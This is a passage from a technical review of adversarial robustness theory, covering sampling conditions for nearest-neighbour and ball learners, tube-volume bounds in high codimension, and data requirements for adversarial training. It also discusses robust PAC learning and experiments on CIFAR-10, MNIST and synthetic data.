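A single δ for the whole manifold is often more than a nearest-neighbour classifier needs. As in surface reconstruction, the density can vary from place to place, and the same proof gives an adaptive condition for classification. Let R(p) be the distance from p to the nearest other class. Replacing 2r with R(p) in steps 2 and 4 shows that it is enough for each point p to have a training point within

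R(p) − 2ε

Where the classes are closest, R(p) is 2r and the adaptive condition is the same as the original. Where the nearest other class is 10r away and ε = 0.5r, the allowed gap is 9r instead of r. The larger gap doesn't help the ball learner, because its balls have radius r everywhere. On the parallel sheets, R(p) is the same at every point, so the adaptive condition doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

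Training points may also lie slightly off the manifold. If each is within τ of its class manifold, a point of the wrong class can be τ closer to q than step 4 allows, at a distance of 2r − ε − τ. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the nearest-neighbour condition becomes

δ ≤ 2(r − ε) − τ

where δ is the distance from manifold points to the noisy samples. If the noise has moved the points of an originally clean δ₀-cover, δ can be as large as δ₀ + τ, and the requirement on the clean cover is δ₀ ≤ 2(r − ε − τ). Noise of size τ thus costs as much as raising the attacker's budget by τ.

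### Convergence to the decision axis

The boundary of the nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the decision axis at a rate that is easy to derive on the sheets. Let z be a boundary point at height h above the first sheet. Its nearest training points on the two sheets are equally far away, at sideways distances α and β, neither of which exceeds δ. Then

h² + α² = (2 − h)² + β²

which gives h − 1 = (β² − α²)/4. The boundary therefore lies within δ²/4 of the midplane. Halving δ brings it four times closer. Displacements in the unused normal directions add the same amount to both sides and cancel.

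Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem for curved manifolds gives an explicit rate, but its hypothesis can never hold. It requires the boundary point to be less than r from each class manifold, while the two distances must add up to at least 2r.

A weaker argument still shows that the boundary converges to the decision axis, the set of points equally far from the two manifolds. Suppose a boundary point z is at distances D₁ and D₂ from the manifolds. Its nearest training point on each manifold is at most δ further away than the manifold itself, and these two training points are equally far from z, so D₁ and D₂ differ by at most δ. This difference vanishes as δ shrinks to 0. Because D₁ + D₂ is at least 2r, the smaller distance is at least r − δ/2. The boundary therefore stays at least that far from the data, which again proves the nearest-neighbour condition.

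### Random samples and uncertain labels

Real training sets are random draws, which leave gaps and clusters. If a cover divides a manifold into N equally likely cells, putting at least one random sample in each takes about N ln N draws, so for N = 10³⁰ it takes about 69 times as many samples as cells. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) proved that if the classes are more than 2r apart, the share of the data on which a single-nearest-neighbour classifier is both right and robust approaches 100% as the random sample grows, for every perturbation budget below r. The result does not give the number of samples needed.

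A classifier can become accurate as it gets more data without becoming robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give the example of a histogram classifier, which repeatedly splits the input space into smaller cells and takes a majority vote in each. One class lies between 0 and 0.25 on a line, and the other between 0.5 and 1. The cell between 0.25 and 0.5 never receives a training point, so the classifier gives it a default label. If the default is the second class, an attacker who can move points by up to 0.1 can fool the classifier on every point between 0.15 and 0.25, a fifth of the data, even with unlimited training samples.

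All these results for a single neighbour assume that each training label is certain. One mislabelled training point gives its whole Voronoi cell the wrong label, and denser sampling does not increase the distance an attack must move an input to reach such a cell. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies data whose labels are partly random. Its target classifier gives each input the most probable label at the nearest point of the data, so the boundary is equally far from the two classes. A vote among several neighbours converges to this classifier if the number of neighbours grows faster than log n, where n is the size of the training set, but becomes a vanishing share of n. With only about log n neighbours, convergence can fail even though accuracy still approaches its best possible value, because a few small patches where chance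 has put too many wrong labels together barely reduce accuracy but still give an attacker a target when one is within reach.

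## Why do balls around training points miss most of the region at risk?

The ideal ball learner uses balls whose radius is the half-gap r, and its sampling condition does not depend on the input dimension d. Ordinary adversarial training is closer to using smaller balls of radius ε, the size of the attack, because it usually defends each training point against perturbations up to that size. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that in high codimension, these smaller balls fill almost none of the ε-tube, the region that a robust classifier must label correctly.

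### The volume bound

Write V(m) for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions, which is π^(m/2)/Γ(m/2 + 1). Suppose that n training points lie on a k-dimensional manifold M, and let |M| be its k-dimensional volume (the length of a curve or the area of a surface). If ε is no larger than the distance from M to its medial axis, then

share of the tube inside the balls ≤ ( V(d) / V(d − k) ) · nεᵏ / |M|

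The proof compares the volume of the balls with the volume of the tube. Each ball has volume V(d)ε^d, so n balls, which may overlap, fill at most nV(d)ε^d. At every point of M, the tube contains a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε perpendicular to M, and the limit on ε keeps these perpendicular balls from meeting. Each has volume V(d − k)ε^(d−k), so the volume of the tube is at least |M|V(d − k)ε^(d−k). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the bound.

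The ratio V(d)/V(d − k) is at most (2π/(d − k))^(k/2). So if the codimension grows while the manifold, the sample and ε stay fixed, the share of the tube inside the balls tends to 0.

For some curved manifolds, the lower bound on the tube's volume is slightly too high. The exact volume comes from a formula by Hermann Weyl, which Katz (2021), in *Detecting intrinsic global geometry of an obstacle via the layered scattering*, gives with explicit coefficients. For a closed surface it is

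V(d − 2)ε^(d−2) · ( |M| + 2πχε²/d )

where χ is the Euler characteristic: 2 for a sphere, 0 for a doughnut and negative for a surface with two or more holes. A negative χ makes the tube smaller than the proof assumes. The limit on ε also limits how sharply the surface can bend, which keeps the shortfall to at most a fraction 2/d of the volume. The share still tends to 0.

### Why the balls miss so much

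If we ignore the edges of a flat sheet, the tube's cross-section at each point of the sheet is a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε. The fraction of the tube's volume within distance s of the sheet is therefore (s/ε)^(d−k). In codimension 500, only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of the volume is within 0.99ε of the sheet. A random point of the tube is on average about ε/(d − k) from the outer surface.

Now consider which training points have a ball that contains such a point. By Pythagoras, a ball of radius ε reaches a point at height h only if its centre is within √(ε² − h²) of the spot directly below. At the typical height, ε(1 − 1/(d − k)), this sideways distance is about

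ε√(2/(d − k))

In codimension 500 that is 0.063ε, so a ball that covers a disk of radius ε on the sheet covers a disk only about a sixteenth as wide near the top of the tube, where nearly all the volume is.

### A sheet that 200 balls can cover

For k = 2, the numbers are easy to work out. Samples on a square grid with spacing √2·ε are just dense enough for balls of radius ε to cover the sheet. There is one sample for every 2ε² of area, and V(d)/V(d − 2) equals 2π/d, so the bound on the share of the tube is

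(2π/d) · ε² / (2ε²) = π/d

The bound is almost exact in high codimension, because the balls overlap only at heights below 0.71ε, where there is hardly any volume.

The last column below uses the same volumes to give a lower bound on the number of balls of radius 1 needed to cover the whole tube of radius 1 around a sheet of side 20. The total volume of the balls must at least equal that of the tube, which requires at least 400d/(2π) balls. About 200 balls are enough to cover the sheet itself, whatever d is.

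| Input dimension (d) | Sideways reach of a ball at typical height | Largest share of the tube inside the balls | Fewest balls that could cover the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.45ε | 26% | 760 |
| 102 | 0.14ε | 3.1% | 6,500 |
| 502 | 0.063ε | 0.63% | 32,000 |
| 3,072 | 0.026ε | 0.10% | 196,000 |

Including the tube's rounded edges raises the count at d = 502 to about 32,300. These minimums hold even if the centres can be anywhere in space. If the centres must lie on the sheet, as training points would, no finite number of balls is enough, because a ball of radius ε contains a point at height exactly ε only if its centre is directly below that point. This is true even in codimension 1. A higher codimension increases the share of the tube that the balls miss.

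The balls fill a far smaller fraction of the tube when k is larger. With k = 20 and d = 3,072, roughly the values for a CIFAR-10 class, a grid of balls that just covers a flat sheet fills at most about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube.

Coverage can also shrink as the dimension of the manifold grows, even when the codimension is low. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a unit sphere in d dimensions, which has codimension 1. For ε = 1, the tube is a ball of radius 2, so n balls of radius 1 fill at most n/2^d of it. At d = 50, a trillion samples cover less than 0.1% of the tube.

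### Training at a larger radius than the attack

The volume theorem seems to conflict with the ball learner's sampling condition, but the two results concern balls of different sizes. If the balls have radius b, the condition for a flat sheet, away from its edges, becomes

δ ≤ √(b² − ε²)

The ideal ball learner has b = r, which is larger than ε, so a finite sample is enough at any codimension. The volume theorem has b = ε, which would require δ = 0.

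The two parallel sheets show how quickly a larger radius helps. The half-gap is 1 and the grid spacing is √2, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments. For an attack of size ε = 0.5, balls of different radii cover these shares of the tube:

| Ball radius (b) | Share covered at d = 12 | Share covered at d = 502 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.55 | 15% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 49% |
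| 1 | 97% | 96% |

At d = 502, making the balls a tenth larger raises their coverage about fiftyfold. At b = 1, codimension makes almost no difference. The loss of coverage at high codimension comes from training at the same radius the attacker uses. A defender can avoid this loss by training at a larger radius, but only up to the half-gap.

The ideal ball learner needs many more samples than a nearest-neighbour classifier, and this gap is the same at every codimension. The volume theorem therefore does not explain the gap, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present it as an explanation. Both results involve the narrowing of a ball with height. With b = r, this narrowing introduces a factor that depends on k, and with b = ε, the effect also grows with d − k.

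The theorem is also specific to ℓ2 distance. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and the two sheets run parallel to the coordinate axes, so the cubes keep their full width up to height ε. Cubes of half-side ε that cover such a sheet also cover its ℓ∞ tube away from the edges, at every codimension. The penalty returns if the data are tilted relative to the axes. For a line along the diagonal, where all coordinates change equally, a cube contains a given point of the tube only if the cube's centre lies on a particular stretch of the line, whose ℓ∞ length averages 2ε/d over the tube.

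### Typical points and worst points

The share of the tube inside the balls is the probability that a random point of the tube lies in a ball. An attacker chooses the point, so even high coverage may offer little protection. In the last row of the table, the balls miss only about 4% of the tube. The missed region lies above and around the centres of the grid squares, and an attacker with ε = 0.5 can reach it from any point of the sheet within 0.5 of a centre. These points make up 39% of the sheet.

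The difference between random and worst-case points grows with dimension. Suppose that a flat decision boundary passes an image in 3,072 dimensions at a distance of only ε/10. The boundary cuts off less than a ten-millionth of the ball of radius ε around the image, so random sampling would almost never reveal the error, while an attacker needs only a tenth of the budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the general relation. A flat boundary that cuts off a fixed share p of the ball, where p is at most a half, is at a distance of about

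(ε/√d) · Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

from its centre, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the model analysed there, a classifier that must be right on the entire ball pays a cost in accuracy that does not shrink as d grows. If it may be wrong on a fixed share of the ball, however small, the cost falls in proportion to 1/√d.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst perturbation to change the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to non-linear classifiers and to attackers who can search only a random subspace for the worst perturbation.

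Real networks show the same contrast, although the dangerous directions are not isolated. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random combinations of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so each image had a large subspace in which the boundary was close almost everywhere. But 50 directions out of 3,072 account for only 1.6% of the squared length of an average random perturbation, so random points in the full ball would reveal little about them.

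Errors on the data manifold can have a similar effect. *Adversarial Spheres*, a study of two concentric spheres in a high number of dimensions d, proves that a model which misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere is vulnerable to perturbations proportional in size to 1/√d. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of a unit sphere in 502 dimensions, at least half of the sphere lies within about 0.14 of an error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats this vulnerability as a general property of high-dimensional spaces, independent of the details of training.

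### What happens outside the balls

A classifier can be right on the rest of the tube even if the balls cover only a small share of it. Concluding that it is wrong there requires assuming that it behaves arbitrarily outside the balls, and the ball learner's need for extra samples rests on the same assumption.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own experiment is evidence against that assumption. They trained networks on the sheets against perturbations of length up to 1. Accuracy on attacked test points, averaged over attack sizes, was 0.94 in codimension 10 and 0.87 in codimension 500. They attribute the fall to the balls covering a smaller fraction of the tube. But each test point is exactly 1 from its nearest training points, so any perturbation perpendicular to the sheet takes it outside every ball in both codimensions. The fall must therefore have more to do with how the network extends its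 labels beyond the balls. Even in codimension 500, it usually extended them correctly.

Image networks also generalise beyond their training balls. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from test images, which lie far outside the balls around training photographs. But the benefit seems to weaken with distance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured how far each test image was from its nearest training images, using a network's features instead of raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, the robustness of the adversarially trained networks of the time fell gradually as this distance grew. The distance is between features, not inputs, so it cannot be compared directly with the radius of a ball or with δ.

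## Does adversarial training of real networks need as much data as the theory suggests?

A real network can do better than the ideal ball learner if it correctly labels points outside its training balls, or worse if training fails to find a boundary that is correct inside them.

### Three grids on the two sheets

The theory makes exact, testable predictions for the two parallel sheets. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell extended their training experiment to grids of three densities, again using training perturbations of length up to 1 and test points at the centres of the grid squares.

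Solving the flat-sheet sampling conditions for ε shows that, at these points, the ideal ball learner is guaranteed to withstand attacks of size up to √(1 − δ²), and nearest neighbours up to 1 − δ²/4.

| Training points (both sheets) | δ | Ideal ball learner safe up to ε | Nearest neighbours safe up to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1,682 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 6,498 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

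Denser grids made the network more robust, especially in low codimension, but robustness still fell as the codimension rose. Even with 6,498 points, the network was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take this to confirm their sampling theorem.

The gap is too large for that explanation. By the theorem, the ball learner needs between two and four times as many samples as nearest neighbours when k = 2, yet the network did worse than nearest neighbours with 14 times as many. The network's robustness also depended on codimension, while the ball learner's limits in the table do not. On the sparsest grid, the balls give no protection at the centres, so failures there are compatible with the theorem. On the two denser grids, any error at an ε below 0.87 lies inside a ball that the network trained on, so training fell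 short of the ideal guarantee.

The training radius is one likely cause. Balls of radius 1 around two opposite training points touch halfway between the sheets, so an attacker can move both points to the same input. If the network gives the first class probability p there, the two losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), and their average is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A network that gives both classes 50% everywhere has exactly this loss, so if the attack in the inner step always found the worst perturbation, the ideal boundary would not have a lower training loss than that network. A radius of 0.9 would avoid the conflict, and on the 1,682-point grid it would still guarantee robustness up to √(0.81 − 0.25), or 0.75.

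The attack in the inner step was also weak. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that, in a two-dimensional version of the sheets, adversarial training left the loss almost flat around the data. Their projected gradient descent attack moved partly along the sheet and stopped short of the boundary. Attacks that used only the gradient's direction, and not its size, went straight to the boundary. A network can therefore resist the attack it trained on and still misclassify points in parts of the balls.

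The comparison also flatters nearest neighbours, which owe their perfect score to the matching grids on the two sheets.

### A model in which every learner needs more data

The sheets show the shortcomings of one training method, but the √d gap that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) applies to every method.

In their model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is around 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate has a much larger standard deviation σ, of order d^(1/4). Any single coordinate is therefore weak evidence of the class, but all of them together identify it almost perfectly.

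A simple learner flips the sign of the examples from the second class, averages all n examples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the right value plus an error of about σ/√n. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel out. An ℓ∞ attacker, however, lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so under attack the errors add up. The errors stop mattering only when σ/√n is about 1/ε or less, which takes around ε²σ² examples. Since σ² grows like √d, the number of examples needed does too.

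For instance, let d be 10,000 and σ be 5. A single training example gives an accuracy above 99.9%, but an attack with ε = 0.5 reduces this to almost 0. With ten examples, accuracy under the same attack is about 99%.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that their bound on the number of balls needed to cover the ε-tube resembles this result. For k = 1, it also grows like √d. But their bound applies only to the number of balls, and the two models have little in common. Gaussian clouds fill the whole input space and overlap, so their codimension and half-gap are both 0.

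If the data fill the space and the classifier can take any shape, the known guarantees require far more data. Morris and colleagues prove that adversarial training on a finite sample stays close to the best boundary if the number of samples is at least about ε^(−Cd), where d is the dimension of the space and C is a constant between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and C = 2, that means 10,000 samples in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. The guarantee requires this many because the boundary could pass anywhere, so every small ball in the space needs samples. For data on a k-dimensional manifold, the size of a δ-cover grows only as δ^(−k).

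### The best learner in the worst case

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, ask how much data the best learner needs for the worst-case data distribution. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning compares the learner with a fixed class of classifiers. The VC dimension of the class, v, is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, v is d + 1. If some member of the class makes no errors, a learner needs on the order of v/α samples to reduce its error rate to α with a fixed level of confidence.

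Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the same number of samples, up to a constant factor, is enough when the classifier must also be right on every perturbation the attacker may use. This holds for any set of allowed perturbations, including balls of any radius in any norm. They prove a matching result for classes in which no member is perfectly robust. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the first result slightly earlier by a different method. The previous bound, from 2019, could be exponential in v.

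Neither proof uses adversarial training alone. Theorists usually idealise adversarial training as robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks a member of the class that leaves the fewest training examples open to attack. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this method, like any other learner that must pick a single member of the class, can fail however much data it has, even when v is 1.

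A simplified example shows why. Take 3n possible inputs, all with the correct label +. For each set of 2n inputs, the class has one classifier that outputs + everywhere except at a single point. This point is different for each classifier, and an attacker can reach it from any of the n inputs outside the set. The real data are a random set of 2n inputs, so the classifier for that set is perfectly robust. A learner that has seen n examples cannot tell which classifier that is. Whichever one it picks is open to attack from n inputs, which on average include at least a quarter of the data. But no two classifiers are wrong at the same point, so a majority vote among any three is correct everywhere.

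Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner uses such a vote. It forms subsets of the training set by keeping each example with probability ½, runs robust empirical risk minimisation on each, and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. The main step of the proof counts the vote's errors on examples that its classifiers were not trained on. Suppose some member of the class robustly labels m training examples, and leave out each example in turn. The left-out example is a failure if the vote over all subsets of the others is wrong at some point z that an attacker can reach from it. Let q be the number of failures, and fix one such z for each.

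1. For each failure, at least half of the subsets without that example produce a classifier that is wrong at its z. That is at least a quarter of all subsets, so the average subset is wrong at q/4 or more of the q points. At least 1/16 of all subsets must then be wrong at q/5 or more.
2. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of right and wrong answers at q points, where e is 2.718… and q is at least v. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at least 1/(16(eq/v)^v) of all subsets.
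3. A classifier trained on a subset that contains an example is right at that example's z. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so.

Together these steps give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v. As q increases, the left side grows much faster than the right, and the inequality fails once q exceeds 60v. So at most 60v of the m examples are failures, and the expected error rate under attack is at most about 60v/m. This bound does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets.

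### Why the two kinds of theorem agree

The geometric theorem assumes the worst classifier among those that are correct on all the balls around the training points. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead combine many classifiers by vote. Each is correct on the perturbation sets of its own subset of the training data, and the vote removes most of the errors they make elsewhere. One learner can therefore need more data than another for the same problem.

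Robustness can still require extra data on a particular task, because v refers to a class that contains a robust classifier, and that class may have to be much larger than one that only needs to contain an accurate classifier. In Li and colleagues' example of randomly labelled grid points, a flat boundary is accurate on unperturbed data, and v for flat boundaries is d + 1. A class that contains a robust classifier for every labelling of the grid must have a v at least as large as the number of grid positions, which is exponential in d.

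The Gaussian model is also consistent with the worst-case result. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the worst distribution requires on the order of d samples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian clouds require fewer, since one sample is enough for accuracy and about √d are enough for robustness.

The new bounds are of little direct use for real networks. Even for a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, 60v/m drops below 1 only with more than 184,000 images, and v for a large network is in the millions or higher. The vote can also require a huge amount of computation. Montasser proves that, for some classes, a learner that relies on robust empirical risk minimisation must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, regardless of how much data it has. Ordinary learning needs only three runs of non-robust empirical risk minimisation. For linear classifiers, however, the number of robust runs grows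 only in proportion to v. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would improve robustness in practice.

### Robust overfitting

With longer adversarial training, a network's loss on attacked training images can keep falling while its accuracy on attacked test images gets worse. Rice and colleagues described this in 2020 as robust overfitting. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that accuracy on unperturbed test images stays stable. An ordinary test would therefore not reveal the problem. Geometrically, the network improves inside the balls it trains on and gets worse in other parts of the ε-tube.

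One possible cause is noise in the labels. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a smooth function that predicts a numerical label, with squared error as the loss. Suppose that random noise in the labels has variance s², the training loss without an attack is T, and the function changes by at most L per unit of distance. The gap between test loss and training loss under attack is then at least

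s² − (√T + Lε)²

With s² = 0.25, T = 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth function that fits the noise must therefore do worse under attack on new data. But this lower bound is largest at ε = 0, so it describes ordinary overfitting and does not explain why overfitting hurts robustness more than accuracy.

A similar problem appears in training methods that use no attacks, so weak attacks during training are not the whole explanation either. Certified training produces networks with proofs, for many test images, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. In the family of such networks that *LipNeXt* (2026) describes, accuracy on unperturbed images kept improving as the networks grew, but the share of images with a proof fell. Adding synthetic images to the training set solved the problem.

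### Millions of synthetic images

According to Huang and colleagues, synthetic images are also arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting in adversarial training. The images come from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. In the standard recipe for CIFAR-10, the diffusion model learns only from the classifier's own 50,000 training images, then generates millions more for adversarial training.

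The effect is large. The table shows RobustBench results for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first two rows come from the same paper, but the other rows use training methods that differ in more than their data.

| Extra training images | Year | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Additional real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
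| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The 50 million images from 2023 helped more than 100 million images from 2021 did, which suggests that quality matters as well as quantity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports that higher-quality synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient. Huang and colleagues are less sure that quality is the main factor, because synthetic images are also easier to classify than real ones.

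Longer training explains little of the gain. With 1 million synthetic images, doubling the training of a smaller network from 400 to 800 passes raised robust accuracy only from 63.35% to 63.96%. The same network reached 67.31% with 20 million images and 2,400 passes.

The diffusion model is trained only on the original 50,000 images, so those images must contain enough information for a robust accuracy of about 70%. Standard adversarial training on the same images reaches only about 57%. Much of the apparent shortage of data is therefore a weakness of the training method, as the PAC results also suggest. A plausible geometric explanation is that the diffusion model learns the shape of the class manifolds and fills in the gaps between the real samples, so that the training balls cover more of the tube.

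Huang and colleagues improved robustness by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. Without any synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 50 million synthetic images and a transformer network, the gain was smaller, from 71.31% to 72.03%. They then matched the features of a similar network trained to classify noisy images instead of generating clean ones. In a test with 1 million synthetic images, this reduced robust accuracy from 63.35% without matching to 62.62%, which suggests that the benefit depends on features learned by generating images.

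### How far more data has taken robust accuracy

The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench in April 2026 was 73.71%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024 with a very large WideResNet and 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' original method, without extra data, scores 44.04% on the same ranking. The second-place network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, but a stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

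These figures depend strongly on ε. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network is 72.03% accurate at the full budget of 8/255 and 91.74% accurate at a quarter of that budget, which is close to its 95.13% accuracy without an attack.

On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, their best network has a robust accuracy of 56.42% and an accuracy of 76.30% on unperturbed images. It was trained on 4 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. Without the synthetic images, the same method reached a robust accuracy of 51.77%. Both versions started from DINOv3, a network already trained on a large collection of other images, so the number of images used in adversarial training understates the total data used.

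Even 300 million images are far too few for the cover that the ball learner needs on CIFAR-10. The networks still resist attacks on almost three quarters of test images, so they must extend their labels well beyond the training balls. By this measure, they need far less data than the theorem for the ball learner suggests, although the theorem requires that there be no errors anywhere in the tube.

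Progress towards that stricter goal is slow. Going from 50 million to 300 million synthetic images, together with a larger network, added only three percentage points. If every further sixfold increase added another three, reaching 90% would take several trillion images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarises scaling studies on CIFAR-10, which find that robust accuracy rises with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%. That ceiling is a projection, since no network has come close to it. It arises partly because some perturbations within the budget change an image so much that people also misjudge it. For those images the correct label no longer holds throughout the ε-tube, so more data cannot make a classifier right about them.

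## Do nearest-neighbour rules and Voronoi-cell training work on real data?

The sampling theorem for nearest neighbours assumes that every input near the data has one certain label and that the training set covers the class manifolds closely. Real data can violate both assumptions. When labels are uncertain, a nearest-neighbour classifier can lose all its robustness, no matter how much training data it has.

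### Uncertain labels

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied a classifier that takes a vote among the K nearest training points. Suppose the label of an input x is partly random, as with a blurred digit, and the probability of each label varies smoothly around x. They proved that if K stays fixed while the training set grows, the distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted label shrinks to 0.

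The proof places many small, separate balls close to x. With enough data, each ball contains at least K training points, so the votes at the centres of the balls are independent of each other. Each label has some fixed chance of winning any given vote unanimously, so with enough balls, each label almost certainly wins at least one vote. An attacker can therefore find both predictions within any distance of x, however small.

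A larger K delays this failure but does not prevent it. If 10% of labels are wrong and K = 1, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 balls within an attacker's reach gives the wrong label. Reaching the same chance takes about 270 balls when K = 5 and 14 million when K = 25. The problem is hard to detect from accuracy, which settles at 82% with K = 1 and the same noise, when the best possible is 90%.

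These results are consistent with the guarantee for separated classes, which assumes that labels are certain. If no label is wrong, the vote within a ball cannot be wrong by chance. Wang and colleagues prove that nearest neighbours are accurate and robust in the interior of regions where labels are certain, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe their theorem as complementary to that result.

Increasing K along with the number of training points, n, can also restore robustness. Wang and colleagues proved that a K of order √(dn log n) is enough for the classifier to become as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives every input its most probable label. They consider this K too large to use. For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, it would be about 23,000 before any constant factor, but the training set has only about 6,000 images of each digit. They did not determine whether robustness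 requires so many neighbours. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2021 theorem, in which K only has to grow faster than log n, suggests that fewer are enough. The chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially with K, while the number of separate balls grows no faster than n.

### Removing training points

Wang and colleagues' practical alternative keeps K = 1 but removes training points that are likely to cause problems. It first takes a majority vote among the neighbours of each training point. With their settings and 2,000 training points, each vote uses 157 neighbours and counts only if more than 95% of them agree. The method keeps a point if its label matches the vote and every training point within distance ε has the same label and the same vote. It then adds back as many of the other points as possible without leaving two points of different classes within ε of each other.

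Wang and colleagues tested the pruned classifier on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, on seven physical measurements of abalones, and on MNIST 1s and 7s. On the first two, it was more accurate under direct attack than ordinary nearest neighbours at every attack size. It also beat nearest neighbours with adversarial examples added to the training set. On MNIST, it did slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones. They attribute the difference to how sparsely the 2,000 MNIST images sample a 784-dimensional space.

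Even with unlimited data, this method only approaches the robustness of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which can be poor. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is + with probability 0.9, except in a pocket of width 0.01 near the middle, where the probability is 0.4. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels the pocket − and is 89.7% accurate. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can push nearby points into the pocket and points in the pocket out of it, which cuts accuracy to 71.1%. A classifier that labels every point + is 89.5% accurate with or without an attacker.

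In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues defined an optimally robust classifier, which maximises accuracy under attack. They approximate it by removing training points until the remaining points from different classes are at least 2ε apart, a method they call adversarial pruning. In their tests, it did about as well as or better than earlier defences for nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that nearest neighbours with adversarial pruning converge to the optimally robust classifier as the training set grows.

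### How far apart are real classes?

Pruning has little to do on benchmark images, because their classes are already further apart than 2ε. The 2020 measurements by Yang and colleagues show this for MNIST and part of ImageNet as well as for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (all in ℓ∞ distance, without a few noisy or duplicate images):

| Images | Usual ε | Closest two training images | Closest test and training images | Largest possible half-gap (r) |
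|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

These distances can only shrink as the sample grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports larger minimum distances, 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, using only 10,000 images from each. The corresponding ℓ2 distances were 3.03 and 3.61.

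Nearest neighbours also need a dense sample, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 both fall far short of one. At ε = 0.3, the sampling condition requires every possible digit image to have a training image within 0.14 of it at every pixel. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) notes that the ℓ∞ distance between two images is nearly always close to 1. The sampling theorem therefore gives no guarantee for nearest neighbours on MNIST, and only tests can show how robust they are. The paper compares datasets by ℓ2 distance instead of ℓ∞, and on altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, robust accuracy mostly rose with the ℓ2 distance between classes.

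### Tests on circles and digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ran such tests in 2018. On the two circles, nearest neighbours resisted almost all of the attacks made against the networks. Resisting attacks made against a different classifier proves little by itself, but the sampling theorem supports the result here. A thousand random points on the outer circle have a largest gap of about 0.14, so δ is about 0.07. Nearest neighbours therefore classify correctly under any attack with ε up to about 0.96.

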